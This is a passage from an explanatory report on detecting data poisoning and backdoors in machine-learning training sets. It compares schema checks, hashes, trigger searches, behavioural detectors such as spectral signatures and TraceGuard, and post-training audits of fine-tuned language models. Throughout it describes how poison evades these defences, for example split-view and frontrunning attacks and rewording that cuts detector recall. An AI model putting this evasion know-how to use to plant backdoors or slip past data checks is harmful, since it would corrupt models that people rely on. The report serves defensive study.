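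A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends it where flags go straight to a person with limited time. But the curve shows precision only at the base rate of the test set. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, Williams (2020) tested a classifier on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, then on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The second curve was lower, and Williams could predict it closely from the first by putting the new ratio into the formula for precision.

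If one document in a million is poisoned, a test set with that base rate would need millions of documents to include even a few poisoned ones. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) instead recommends a test set with enough examples of both kinds to measure the true-positive and false-positive rates well. The tester can then calculate a precision-recall curve for any base rate.

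This calculation can change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that combines several. The ensemble caught about 6% more of the generated images, but its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. By the odds formula, precision on an evenly split test set would be 99.2% for the single detector and 93.6% for the ensemble. The study calculates that if 1% of images were AI-generated, those figures would be 57% and 13%.

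The calculation assumes that the test error rates still apply in use, which depends on what the normal data are like. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. A corpus with many strange but innocent pages could likewise produce far more false alerts than expected from a tidy test set.

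Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. If a detector flags none of 5,000 clean documents, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.06%. At that rate, the detector would still raise 156,000 false flags in the large corpus. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 9 in 10 million, the tester would need to run the detector on about 3.5 million clean documents with no false flags.

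## What do checks for known patterns catch, and what do they miss?

Signature checks look for known bad patterns or broken rules. They catch many kinds of corruption, and an engineer can usually see at once why a check fired. But they miss any attack that obeys the rules, including most attacks made of ordinary text.

### How a schema check works

A schema is a description of what a dataset should contain. For each column, it gives the type of data, such as whole numbers or text. It may also give a range or list of permitted values, or the minimum share of rows with a value in that column.

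TensorFlow Data Validation is the public version of Google's validation system. It reduces a partition to summary statistics, such as the number of rows, the smallest and largest value in each column, and how often each text value occurs, and compares them with the schema. The table gives some of the conditions from TensorFlow's published reference list.

| Rule | The check fires when |
|---|---|
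| Minimum share of rows with a value | rows with a value ÷ all rows is below the minimum |
| Numerical range | the smallest value is below the range or the largest is above it |
| Permitted text values | the share of values outside the list is larger than the schema allows |
| Expected columns | a required column is missing, or a column appears that the schema does not contain |
| Size of the partition | rows today ÷ rows in the previous partition is outside set limits |

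Suppose a schema requires ages to be between 0 and 120 and at least 95% of rows to have an age. If a logging fault leaves only 60% of rows with an age, the 95% rule fires. If the app instead records unknown ages as −1, the range rule fires.

A single −1 in 100 million rows would also trigger the range rule, because the check uses only the smallest and largest values. If one harmless row in 10 million breaks the range, a partition of 100 million rows will contain about ten such rows, and the rule will fire almost every day.

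Rules about permitted values can be more tolerant. An engineer might require only 99% of values to be on the list, to avoid alerts about a few misspellings. But an attacker could then put unlisted values in up to 1% of rows, 10,000 times the one-in-a-million poisoning rate estimated earlier, without setting off the check.

Some columns have no sensible list of permitted values. People can type almost anything into a search box, for example, and a pre-training corpus is mostly free text. A schema can require every document to have some text, valid characters and a source address, but a fluent poisoned document meets all three requirements.

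### How engineers build and revise a schema

Writing rules by hand for thousands of columns would take too long, so the software drafts a schema from existing data. The schema records each column's type and how often it has a value. For text columns with only a few distinct values, it also lists those values. Engineers then correct the draft. If the existing data contain a fault, the draft may include it as normal.

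When later data break a rule, the alert doesn't show whether the data or the rule is wrong, so an engineer has to decide. For example, the code "NO" might appear for the first time in a column of countries. The engineer should add it to the list of allowed codes if the company has just started selling in Norway, but should repair the data if a form has started putting the answer to a yes-or-no question in the wrong column.

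Engineers can also label a column as experimental or out of use, and the software then raises no alert if it goes missing.

Zinkevich and colleagues credit Google's system with catching errors early and saving engineers debugging time. One team used it on a model that helps collect customer feedback inside apps. The check found text values in the live data that never appeared in the training data, because one column was in lower case in the live data but mixed case in the training data. The team converted the training values to lower case, and the model measurably improved. Another team was moving to a new machine-learning platform when the check found that many training examples were missing features. The team traced this to a bug in the program that generated the data.

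These cases show that schema checks find real faults, but both faults were accidental. Neither case shows that a schema check would stop someone who deliberately made bad data conform to the schema.

### Why a fix doesn't prove that an alert was true

Zinkevich and colleagues also counted how often each type of anomaly alert fired across Google's pipelines and how often engineers then fixed the problem. A fix suggests that the alert was true, since engineers seldom spend time repairing good data, but it isn't proof.

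If a team counts an alert as fixed once it stops firing, some false alerts will count as true. A false alert may stop because an engineer loosened the rule or because an unusual but harmless day ended. Other alerts are true but stay unfixed because the team is busy or the repair is difficult.

Suppose a rule fires 100 times and 60 of the alerts later stop. If 15 of those 60 stopped only because somebody loosened the rule, and 10 of the other 40 were real faults that nobody repaired, the true precision is 55%:

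60 − 15 + 10 = 55

The two errors nearly cancel here, but they may not elsewhere. The answer also depends on what counts as a true anomaly. If an alert leads engineers to repair a column the model hardly uses, it is false by Shankar and colleagues' stricter standard. Repair counts leave out every fault the rules missed, so they can't measure recall.

### Unit tests for data

Amazon's main tool, described in *Deequ* (Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, 2018), takes a similar approach. It lets programmers write unit tests for data. In software, a unit test is a short program that checks whether one piece of code does what it should.

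Their example is a model that predicts whether people will click on a film trailer. The test requires:

- every row to have a film, a genre and a record of whether the person clicked;
- every trailer to last between 30 and 300 seconds;
- every genre to be one that appeared in the training data;
- the mix of genres to be similar to the mix in the training data;
- the number of different films to be no larger than the number available.

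The duration rule catches two common mistakes. If somebody switches the column from seconds to milliseconds, a two-minute trailer gets a duration of 120,000 and fails the test. If a program fills in missing durations with 0, those rows fail too. When a test fails, the pipeline can quarantine the data and notify an engineer.

The example checks new data before the model makes predictions, but a team could run the same test on training data. An attacker who wanted to promote a film could create fake clicks on its real trailer. Every row would have a valid film, genre and duration, and a small number of rows would barely change the mix of genres. The data would pass because the test doesn't check whether clicks came from real viewers.

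Both tools were still in use in 2026, but they were developing differently. Kuppala and Witcher (2026) announced in *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* that Google would limit work on TensorFlow Data Validation to security and bug fixes, compatibility updates, and critical fixes from outside contributors. Teams can keep using it, but it is unlikely to gain many new kinds of checks.

Amazon is still developing Deequ. AWS Labs (2026) released version 2.0.16 in March, and its *deequ* package page lists a version 3.0.3. In May, AWS also added a feature to SageMaker Unified Studio that lets users write rules to check data stored in tables or moving through a pipeline (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio now supports data quality rule authoring and evaluation*, 2026).

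### What a hash proves

Schemas test what the data look like, while a cryptographic hash tests whether a file has changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. A provider publishes the hash of a dataset, and a developer who downloads the dataset calculates the hash of the downloaded copy and compares the two. If they match, the developer almost certainly has the file that the provider hashed.

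A matching hash doesn't show that the contents are safe. If a contractor writes poisoned conversations and then hashes the file, the developer's copy will match. It also doesn't show who published the hash. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash listed beside it.

A digital signature deals with this second problem. The provider signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file. A signed provenance record can add where the file came from and how it was processed, but the developer still has to trust the signer.

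In software, for example, the download page for Google's *TFX*, the platform that includes the company's validation system, gives a hash for each file in version 1.21.0 but no provenance record. Users can therefore check that a download matches the published file, but they have no signed record of how it was built or published. The site that hosts the files, a public repository of Python software, also carries a warning that it distributes packages without auditing them.

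Hashes are most useful when data might change between publication and download. Some providers of large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes a "split-view" attack, in which an attacker changes the content at some addresses after the provider has compiled the list. The attacker can do this by taking over expired domains. If the provider also publishes a hash of each original image, the developer can reject any image that no longer matches.

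The difficulty is that websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images for innocent reasons, and each of these changes the hash. Suppose a list contains 1 million images. Since the provider made the list, 50,000 have changed harmlessly and an attacker has replaced 100. A hash check would catch all 100, but only about 0.2% of the rejected images would be malicious:

100 ÷ 50,100 ≈ 0.2%

The check is almost never wrong about which files have changed. Its precision is low only as a test for poisoning, so the developer should reject the changed files automatically and accept losing 5% of the dataset. A hash that ignored small visual changes would reject fewer harmless images, but it would also let an attacker make small changes undetected.

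Hashes don't help with the paper's other attack, "frontrunning", in which an attacker alters a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, so that a saved snapshot includes malicious text. Editors may soon correct the live page, but the snapshot stays the same. If the provider then hashes that snapshot, every developer who downloads it will get a match.

### What official guidance asks for

US security agencies put most weight on this kind of protection. In May 2025, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners published *AI Data Security*, which recommends encryption, digital signatures, provenance tracking, secure storage and trusted infrastructure. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guide's three areas of risk as the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data and drift. The first three of the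 guide's ten steps are to check that sources are reliable, protect data in storage and transport, and use signatures to authenticate revisions.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the guide, which is advisory.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks recommends that providers publish hashes and that developers check their downloads against them. It warns that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult.

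These measures suit an organisation that gets its data from a few known suppliers, because each supplier can sign what it sends. They protect a developer that crawls millions of websites less well. Most web pages carry no signature, and somebody may have poisoned a page before the crawler saved it. The developer can sign the crawl to prevent later tampering, but that signature would also cover the poisoned page.

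### Blocklists, trigger strings and near-duplicates

A blocklist, such as the list of malicious domains in the *JoyAI-LLM Flash* pipeline, is fast to apply and easy to explain, but it checks only a page's address. A new malicious site won't be on the list, and neither will a respectable one whose domain has expired and passed to an attacker. A site may also stay on the list for years after removing its malicious pages.

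Once investigators know a backdoor's trigger, they can search the corpus for it. The precision of that search depends on how often the trigger occurs in normal text. Suppose 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 million contain the trigger. If it's a random string that occurs nowhere else, every match is poisoned. If it's a phrase that also occurs in one normal document in 100,000, there will be about 2,600 innocent matches:

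250 ÷ (250 + 2,600) ≈ 9%

That is still about 100 times the precision of the example detector on the same corpus, and a person could read all 2,850 documents. But the search requires knowing the trigger, so it is more useful for finding the poisoned documents after an attack has been discovered than for discovering the attack.

A search for near-duplicates needs no trigger, but it assumes that the attacker reused text. One common method breaks each document into overlapping sequences of a few words and measures how many sequences two documents share:

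similarity = sequences in both documents ÷ sequences in either document

If two documents have 100 different sequences each and share 80, they contain 120 different sequences between them, so their similarity is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. A developer sets a threshold, perhaps 80%, and flags pairs above it. A corpus of 260 million documents has about 34 quadrillion pairs, so the software uses compact fingerprints to find likely matches without comparing every pair.

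Duplicate detection could find hundreds of copies of one poisoned page. It would probably miss the documents that Souly and colleagues used, because each combined a passage of ordinary text with random tokens, and any two would share little except the trigger. It would also flag many innocent copies, such as software licences and news stories that appear on several sites. Developers usually remove duplicates automatically, so nobody would need to review these flags.

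### When rules raise too many alerts

A well-chosen rule raises few false alarms because normal data almost never break it. The alert can also show the column, the limit and the offending value, so an engineer can often confirm or dismiss it quickly. Behavioural detectors usually give only a score, which takes longer to investigate.

Rules cause false alarms when ordinary data can break them. For example, a range set from January's sales may be too narrow for December's. Because seasonal changes make exact limits hard to set, Schelter and colleagues let users calculate limits from past data instead.

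Even a low error rate adds up across a wide table. Suppose a partition has 10,000 columns with three rules each, and each rule has a 0.1% chance of firing falsely on a given day:

10,000 × 3 × 0.001 = 30 false alerts a day

A single real fault can also produce many alerts. If one broken log feeds 400 columns, a system that reports each column separately will send 400 alerts. Occasionally the checking software is at fault. The March release of Deequ fixed a bug that made certain rules fail when a filter left no rows to check.

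Loosening the limits reduces alerts but lets more damage through. The completeness rule that Meta's engineers silenced had a fixed limit of this kind. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later reported a method that averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier baseline.

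## How well do behavioural detectors find poisoned examples?

Behavioural detectors can flag a poisoned document that breaks no written rule. In published tests, some catch nearly all the poison from certain attacks. The same detectors miss other attacks almost entirely, and some flag a sizeable share of the data even when none of it is poisoned. Most of the tests also used poisoning rates far above the one in a million estimated earlier.

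Some methods look for outliers in a model's internal representations of the data, and others estimate how each example influences training. Two more score the text directly, one by how unusual a passage is and the other by a language model's rating.

### Outliers in a model's representations

A neural network converts each image or passage into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Inputs that the network treats alike have similar representations. If a network has learned a backdoor, its output depends on the trigger. Examples with the trigger may therefore have very different representations from clean examples with the same label, even if they look ordinary to a person.

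Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a detector on this idea. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, poison included, and then repeats five steps for each label:

1. Compute the representation r of every example with that label, and their average, r̄.
2. Centre the representations by subtracting r̄ from each one.
3. Find v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
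4. Score each example by its squared projection onto v: score = ((r − r̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

The defender then trains a new network on what remains.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers and v is (0.8, 0.6). A poisoned image with a centred representation of (3, 1) has a projection of 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3, so its score is 9. A clean image at (0.5, −0.5) has a projection of 0.1 and a score of 0.01.

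The method works only if the poisoned examples help to determine v. Suppose a share ε of the examples with one label is poisoned, and their average lies d standard deviations from the clean average. The gap adds this much to the variance along the line between the two averages:

added variance = ε × (1 − ε) × d²

If ε is 5% and d is 10, the poison adds 4.75 to the clean data's variance of 1, so v points towards the poison. If ε is one in a million, the same gap adds only 0.0001, and v follows ordinary differences between clean examples.

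Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the gap d is at least √(6/ε) standard deviations, where ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. That is about 11 standard deviations when 5% of the examples are poisoned and about 2,450 when one in a million is. A smaller gap may be enough in practice, since the proof doesn't show that one this large is necessary. But rarity makes the poison harder to detect, as well as lowering the precision of any flags.

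Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories. They added mislabelled images, each with a small mark as the trigger, equal in number to 5% or 10% of one category. The method removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 main results. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but after retraining the trigger worked on 2% of test images, down from 74%.

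They also checked whether a more varied category could hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a single category of pets, and the method still removed every poisoned image from it.

### Why removing a fixed share flags clean data

The rule in step 5 removes the same number of images from every category, including those that nobody poisoned. Suppose an attacker adds 250 images to one CIFAR-10 category and the defender guesses that number exactly. The rule removes 375 images from each category:

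10 × 375 = 3,750 images removed

250 ÷ 3,750 ≈ 6.7%

Even if the method catches every poisoned image, its precision is at most 6.7%. If nobody had poisoned the data, the rule would still remove 3,750 of the 50,000 images, all of them false positives.

Any rule that removes a fixed share of a corpus has a false-positive rate equal to that share when the corpus is clean. If some documents are poisoned, the rule's precision cannot exceed the poisoned share divided by the removed share. For example, if a corpus of 260 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones and a developer removed the most unusual 0.01%, the rule would flag 26,000 documents, of which at most 1% could be poisoned.

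As alerts, these flags tell a person almost nothing about whether an attack has happened, because the rule produces the same number either way.

### Later tests of the same idea

Spectral signatures did much worse against an attack from the following year. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test in which the detector, at its default cutoff, flagged 135 images in a category with 100 poisoned ones. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of categories, and it found almost half for only one pair. Picking 135 images at random would have caught roughly 15 poisoned ones. The researchers had even specified which category was poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know. They attribute the failure to the poisoned images being very close to the clean ones in the network's representations.

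Results also depend heavily on the detector's settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 settings of the spectral signature method against nine attacks on models that work with computer code. For two-thirds of the attacks, the usual settings were not the best. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, the backdoor still worked every time under the usual settings, but only 4.3% of the time under the best settings.

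No single setting was best against every attack. Le and colleagues found the best one for each attack by retraining models on the filtered data and measuring how often the trigger still worked. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make that measurement. Le and colleagues also consider it impractical to assume, as the original method does, that the poisoning rate is known, but their replacement still removes a fixed 10% or 15% of the data.

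Activation clustering uses representations differently. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that a poisoned network gives clean and backdoored examples the same label for different reasons. It recognises a clean example by the usual features of its class, but a backdoored one by the trigger together with features of the class it came from. The method reduces the representations from the network's last hidden layer to fewer dimensions, then splits those for each label into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that here assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.

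K-means produces two groups whether or not the data are poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore needs another test to decide whether one of the groups is suspicious. One option is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested that score on backdoors in models that had only ordinary training. Clean image sets and sets that included backdoored images had overlapping scores, and many clean sets scored higher, so no threshold could have separated the two reliably.

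### How an example influences training

Other detectors measure an example's effect on a model. The simplest signal is loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts an example. A mislabelled photograph often has a high loss because its label conflicts with what the model has learned from other photographs. But a backdoored example may have a low loss once the model has learned to predict its label from the trigger, so a rule that flags only high losses may miss it.

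Influence methods estimate how training on one example changes a particular behaviour. Let T measure the strength of that behaviour, and let L be the loss on the example. The gradient of each, written ∇, lists how it changes as each of the model's parameters increases. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces L, so the change in T is approximately:

change in T ≈ −(step size) × (∇T · ∇L)

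A positive score means that the example strengthens the behaviour. If the behaviour is a backdoor, poisoned examples should tend to have high scores. But the defender has to choose T without knowing what the attacker wants. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) calculated such scores in *TraceGuard* to study their own detector, but they used the poison labels to do it. It is therefore easier to use influence scores after somebody has noticed the bad behaviour than to screen new data with them.

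Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, avoid naming the behaviour in advance. They look for whichever feature of the data has the strongest effect on the model. If g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with a feature when k training examples contain it, the strength of the feature is:

strength = g(k + 1) − g(k)

To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation and flags the examples that contain the strongest feature. They report that it worked in a range of settings.

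### TraceGuard, a detector that chooses how much to remove

Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard for datasets of images paired with text. They reason that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples push it in the same direction, and that this often leaves a repeated pattern in the data. TraceGuard looks for these patterns without training the model that the defender wants to protect.

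It begins with public models that convert images and text into lists of numbers. For each pair, it finds the ten images most similar to the pair's own image and calculates:

support = average similarity between the pair's text and the texts of those ten images

A photograph of a dog with the caption "a ripe banana" would have low support, because the captions of similar photographs would mostly be about dogs. TraceGuard also compares in the other direction, from text to images. It also measures how often a phrase recurs across the collection and how much support rises when it deletes a phrase.

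TraceGuard ranks all the pairs on its six measurements, combines these into five rankings, and counts how many of the five place a pair in the most suspicious 10%. It then considers several possible amounts of data to remove. For each amount, it calculates:

contrast = average count among pairs to be removed − average count among the rest

TraceGuard chooses how many examples to remove by balancing high contrast against coverage. It may then replace the selected examples with another set whose members share an unusual phrase or stand out sharply on a measurement. If no amount has enough contrast, TraceGuard starts with the smallest amount on its list, so it removes something from every dataset, including a clean one.

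Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attacks without adjusting it for each one. It removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The competing filter with the highest recall removed 46.9% and 23.0%. This is good evidence that one detector can catch many different attacks, although there were several kinds of failure that the averages don't show.

The researchers also varied the poisoned share for four of the attacks, three of which appear in the table.

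| Attack | Poisoned share | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Four rates below 5% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 20% | 100% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 10% | 100% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 20% | 3.4% |
| TokenSwap | 25% | 100% |
| TokenSwap | 50% | 92.1% |

TraceGuard missed all the BadCLIP++ poison at the four lower poisoning rates, although it removed 10% of the data each time. When TokenSwap had poisoned 25% of the pairs, TraceGuard caught all the poison but also deleted a third of the clean pairs.

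A low poisoning rate cannot be the whole explanation. In the main test, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison, although the removal figures suggest that only about 0.3% of pairs were poisoned. The tests at different rates used resampled data, so the clean pairs changed too. The models that produce the representations also matter. When Li and colleagues replaced them with another public pair of models, BadCLIP++ recall fell from 100% to 1%.

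Even high recall doesn't guarantee a safe model. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate comparison, the attack succeeded 79% of the time when only the poison TraceGuard had detected was removed, and 1.6% of the time when all of it was removed. Le and colleagues also found that recall was only weakly related to how well an attack worked after filtering.

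### What TraceGuard does to clean data

On clean datasets from a single source, TraceGuard removed between 5% and 10% of the pairs. On a mixture of four clean sources, it removed 20% overall and 41% of the pairs from CC3M, a collection of captioned images. It had removed only 5% of CC3M when tested on that source alone, so mixing the sources changed which ordinary pairs it classed as unusual.

These errors occurred even when several measurements agreed. In the test on CC3M alone, TraceGuard removed 43% of the pairs that ranked in the top 10% on at least three measurements. Li and colleagues conclude that its rules do not reliably leave a dataset intact when it contains no poison.

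TraceGuard provides evidence that a dataset contains an unusual pattern, but not that the pattern serves an attack. A team that used it as an alarm would receive flags from every dataset it checked and would need some other reason to suspect an attack.

### Filters for fine-tuning text

Some detectors score text alone. Some of these learn what normal text is like and flag passages that differ from it, while others use a language model to judge each example. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested both kinds on 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign mathematical questions and answers. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary material for the task.

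Furukawa and Oprea used three anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text. DATE trains a model to solve small exercises about individual tokens and whole passages. SIK converts a numerical summary of each passage into a simpler form before scoring it. Each detector ran on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together. They removed duplicates and flagged the 2% of examples with the highest scores. That cutoff matched the true share of poison in the original mixture, which a real defender wouldn't know.

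A language model also judged every complete example for quality, on criteria such as relevance to the task, safety and privacy.

The researchers summarised each result with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, and one that finds no poison has an F1 of 0. A detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

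| Method | Instructions | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | Not tested | Not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the ten configurations found nothing. The best one, CVDD on responses, had a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 38 poisoned responses and 65 clean ones, and missed about 60 poisoned ones. It found much more poison than random flagging would have, but a team that relied on it would still have trained on most of the poison.

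The judge's precision was 1.7% and its recall was 4.1%, so about four of the roughly 240 examples it flagged were poisoned. Nearly 2% of the original examples were poisoned, so picking at random would have done about as well. The judge screened for poor or unsafe examples, and the poisoned ones were neither. A language model may do better against other attacks, as one did in Lamerton and Roger's small test.

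Furukawa and Oprea tested one attack on one dataset at this stage, so their results don't rule out better filters. Some work from 2025 and 2026 has found data that change how a model behaves even though each example passes inspection on its own.

### Testing the trained model instead of each example

A team can also look for the effects of poison after training. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for attacks that make a fine-tuned model insert particular content, such as a place name, whenever it performs a certain task. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so there is no secret trigger to find. The audit needs the model's outputs from before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data.

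The audit begins with a list of 141 tasks. For each task, it gives the original and fine-tuned models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. It keeps the three tasks with the largest average difference. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the audit samples 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks. It raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original model's.

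Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 108 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It identified the right task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack put the planted content into at least 60% of responses. The missed attacks were mostly weak, so overall recall understates how well the audit finds the most effective attacks.

The audit flagged one of 30 clean models. It flagged that model in all three runs because fine-tuning on dialogue summaries had taught it to write "make sure" repeatedly. A person could see the phrase, find it in the harmless training examples and dismiss the alarm.

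The list of three tasks is essential. When the researchers checked all 141 tasks, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Many checks on one model give many chances for a false alarm. If each check were independent, a false-positive rate of only 0.85% would be enough to flag 70% of clean models:

1 − (1 − 0.0085)^141 ≈ 70%

The audit cannot test tasks that the shorter list leaves out. When Sun and colleagues removed the attacked task from the 141 candidates, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The audit would also do little to detect a backdoor with a secret trigger, since ordinary prompts wouldn't set it off.

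### Why a backdoor can look like a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the attack or the data, no detector can tell a backdoor from a natural feature, because both are patterns that a model learns to associate with an answer. This limit is a more basic cause of the false flags on clean data than poorly chosen thresholds.

Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The resulting model tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat was added. Each altered photograph was a fairly plausible picture of a cat in a hat with the correct label, so a reason to flag it would also apply to a genuine photograph of a cat in a hat.

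An attacker may not need to change the data at all. The photographs labelled "tennis ball" in the original ImageNet already teach models to respond so strongly to a ball that adding one to another picture can change a model's answer. The ball works like a trigger, although nobody planted it. It differs from the hat in the intention of whoever supplied the pictures, which can't be determined from the pictures themselves.

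The argument leaves room for detectors that make assumptions, but an attacker can try to break each assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues describe four common ones:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different representations | An attacker who knows the method can make them similar |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | An attacker can use another form, such as a hat |
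| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Poisoned examples with correct labels may help |
| Common features are enough for the model to perform well | Models also need features that appear in only a few examples |

Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They defend this by pointing out that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the backdoor first. The assumption ties detection to how much damage an attack can do. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so finding it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the data.

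Their experiments concern images, but the difficulty also applies to text. A phrase may recur because an attacker repeated it or because many websites use the same template. Information from outside the data, such as who supplied the pages and when, may be the only way to distinguish the two cases.

### How signature and behavioural detection compare

Behavioural detectors have a clear advantage over signature checks against new attacks. A signature check can find a trigger only after somebody has identified it, while TraceGuard, using the same settings throughout, caught most of the poison from 19 attacks. The advantage shrinks when an attacker knows the detector. For one attack, giving the poisoned pairs two alternative wordings cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 13% without weakening the attack.

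Signature checks usually produce fewer false alarms than behavioural detectors. TraceGuard's average results imply that a flag multiplies the odds of poisoning by about 18, and CVDD's best result implies a factor of about 30. At a base rate of one in a million, a flag would have to multiply the odds by about a million for half of the flags to be right.

Signature alerts are easier to understand than spectral scores, which show only that an example is unusual for its label. The audit by Sun and colleagues is also easier to interpret than a spectral score because it produces a phrase that a person can look up. Even a specific alert can be hard to judge, however. Le and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could distinguish only 4.45% of the poisoned code examples.

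Engineers have to keep revising rules, while behavioural detectors adapt to some changes by themselves. But many of these detectors need computing time for each new dataset, and their settings may stop working when the data or the model changes. Le and colleagues used 1,260 hours of computing on powerful graphics processors to compare settings.

Network security has used both approaches for longer, and anomaly detectors did worse on false alarms in the tests that Axelsson compared. One reason is that normal activity is so varied that much of it looks unusual, which applies equally to training data. TraceGuard's higher losses on the mixed dataset are an example.

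The lack of real attacks to test against is an even greater problem for training data. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied could check its alerts against confirmed intrusions, but poisoning researchers have to create nearly all their own attacks. A high score therefore shows only that a detector works against attacks somebody has already thought of.

The main advantage of monitoring training data rather than network traffic is that false alarms do less harm. A network operator who automatically blocked 5% of legitimate traffic would cause immediate trouble, but a developer with plenty of text may be able to delete 5% of it without much harm. Behavioural detectors are therefore more practical as automatic filters than as a source of alerts. They can also supply phrases for signature checks. If an audit finds a suspicious phrase in a model's answers, the team can search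 the training data for it and examine only the documents that contain it.

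## Why do drift detectors raise so many false alarms?

Drift detectors raise false alarms for two reasons. Any two samples of data differ a little by chance, and a detector may flag that difference as drift. Data also changes in ways that don't hurt the model, and an alert about such a change wastes an engineer's time even though the change is real. More data reduces the effect of chance, but it also lets a detector pick up smaller changes, many of them harmless.

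A drift detector compares a whole batch or partition with reference data, such as the model's training set or last month's records, whereas the detectors in the previous section mostly score single examples.

### Four measures of change

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's borrowers resemble those in the data behind a credit model. The analyst sorts a column into bins, such as age bands. If q is a bin's share of the reference data and p is its share of the new data:

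PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose a column has two bins that each held half of the reference data, and the new data split 60% to 40%. The PSI is 0.1 × ln(1.2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8), or about 0.04, compared with 0 if the shares had stayed the same.

The usual thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) come from a 1994 book on credit scoring, according to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023). A PSI below 0.1 calls for no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the bank should rebuild its model. Some users put the upper limit at 0.2, as *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, does. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people apply these limits without reference to error rates.

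The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. Let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The test finds the point where the two datasets disagree most:

D = largest value of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 40% of the reference rows and 52% of the new rows are for people aged 30 or under, and no other age cutoff gives a bigger gap, D is 0.12. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. It raises an alarm when the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

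The Wasserstein distance adds up the gap over the whole range, where the KS test takes only its largest value:

W = area between the curves F_new(x) and F_ref(x)

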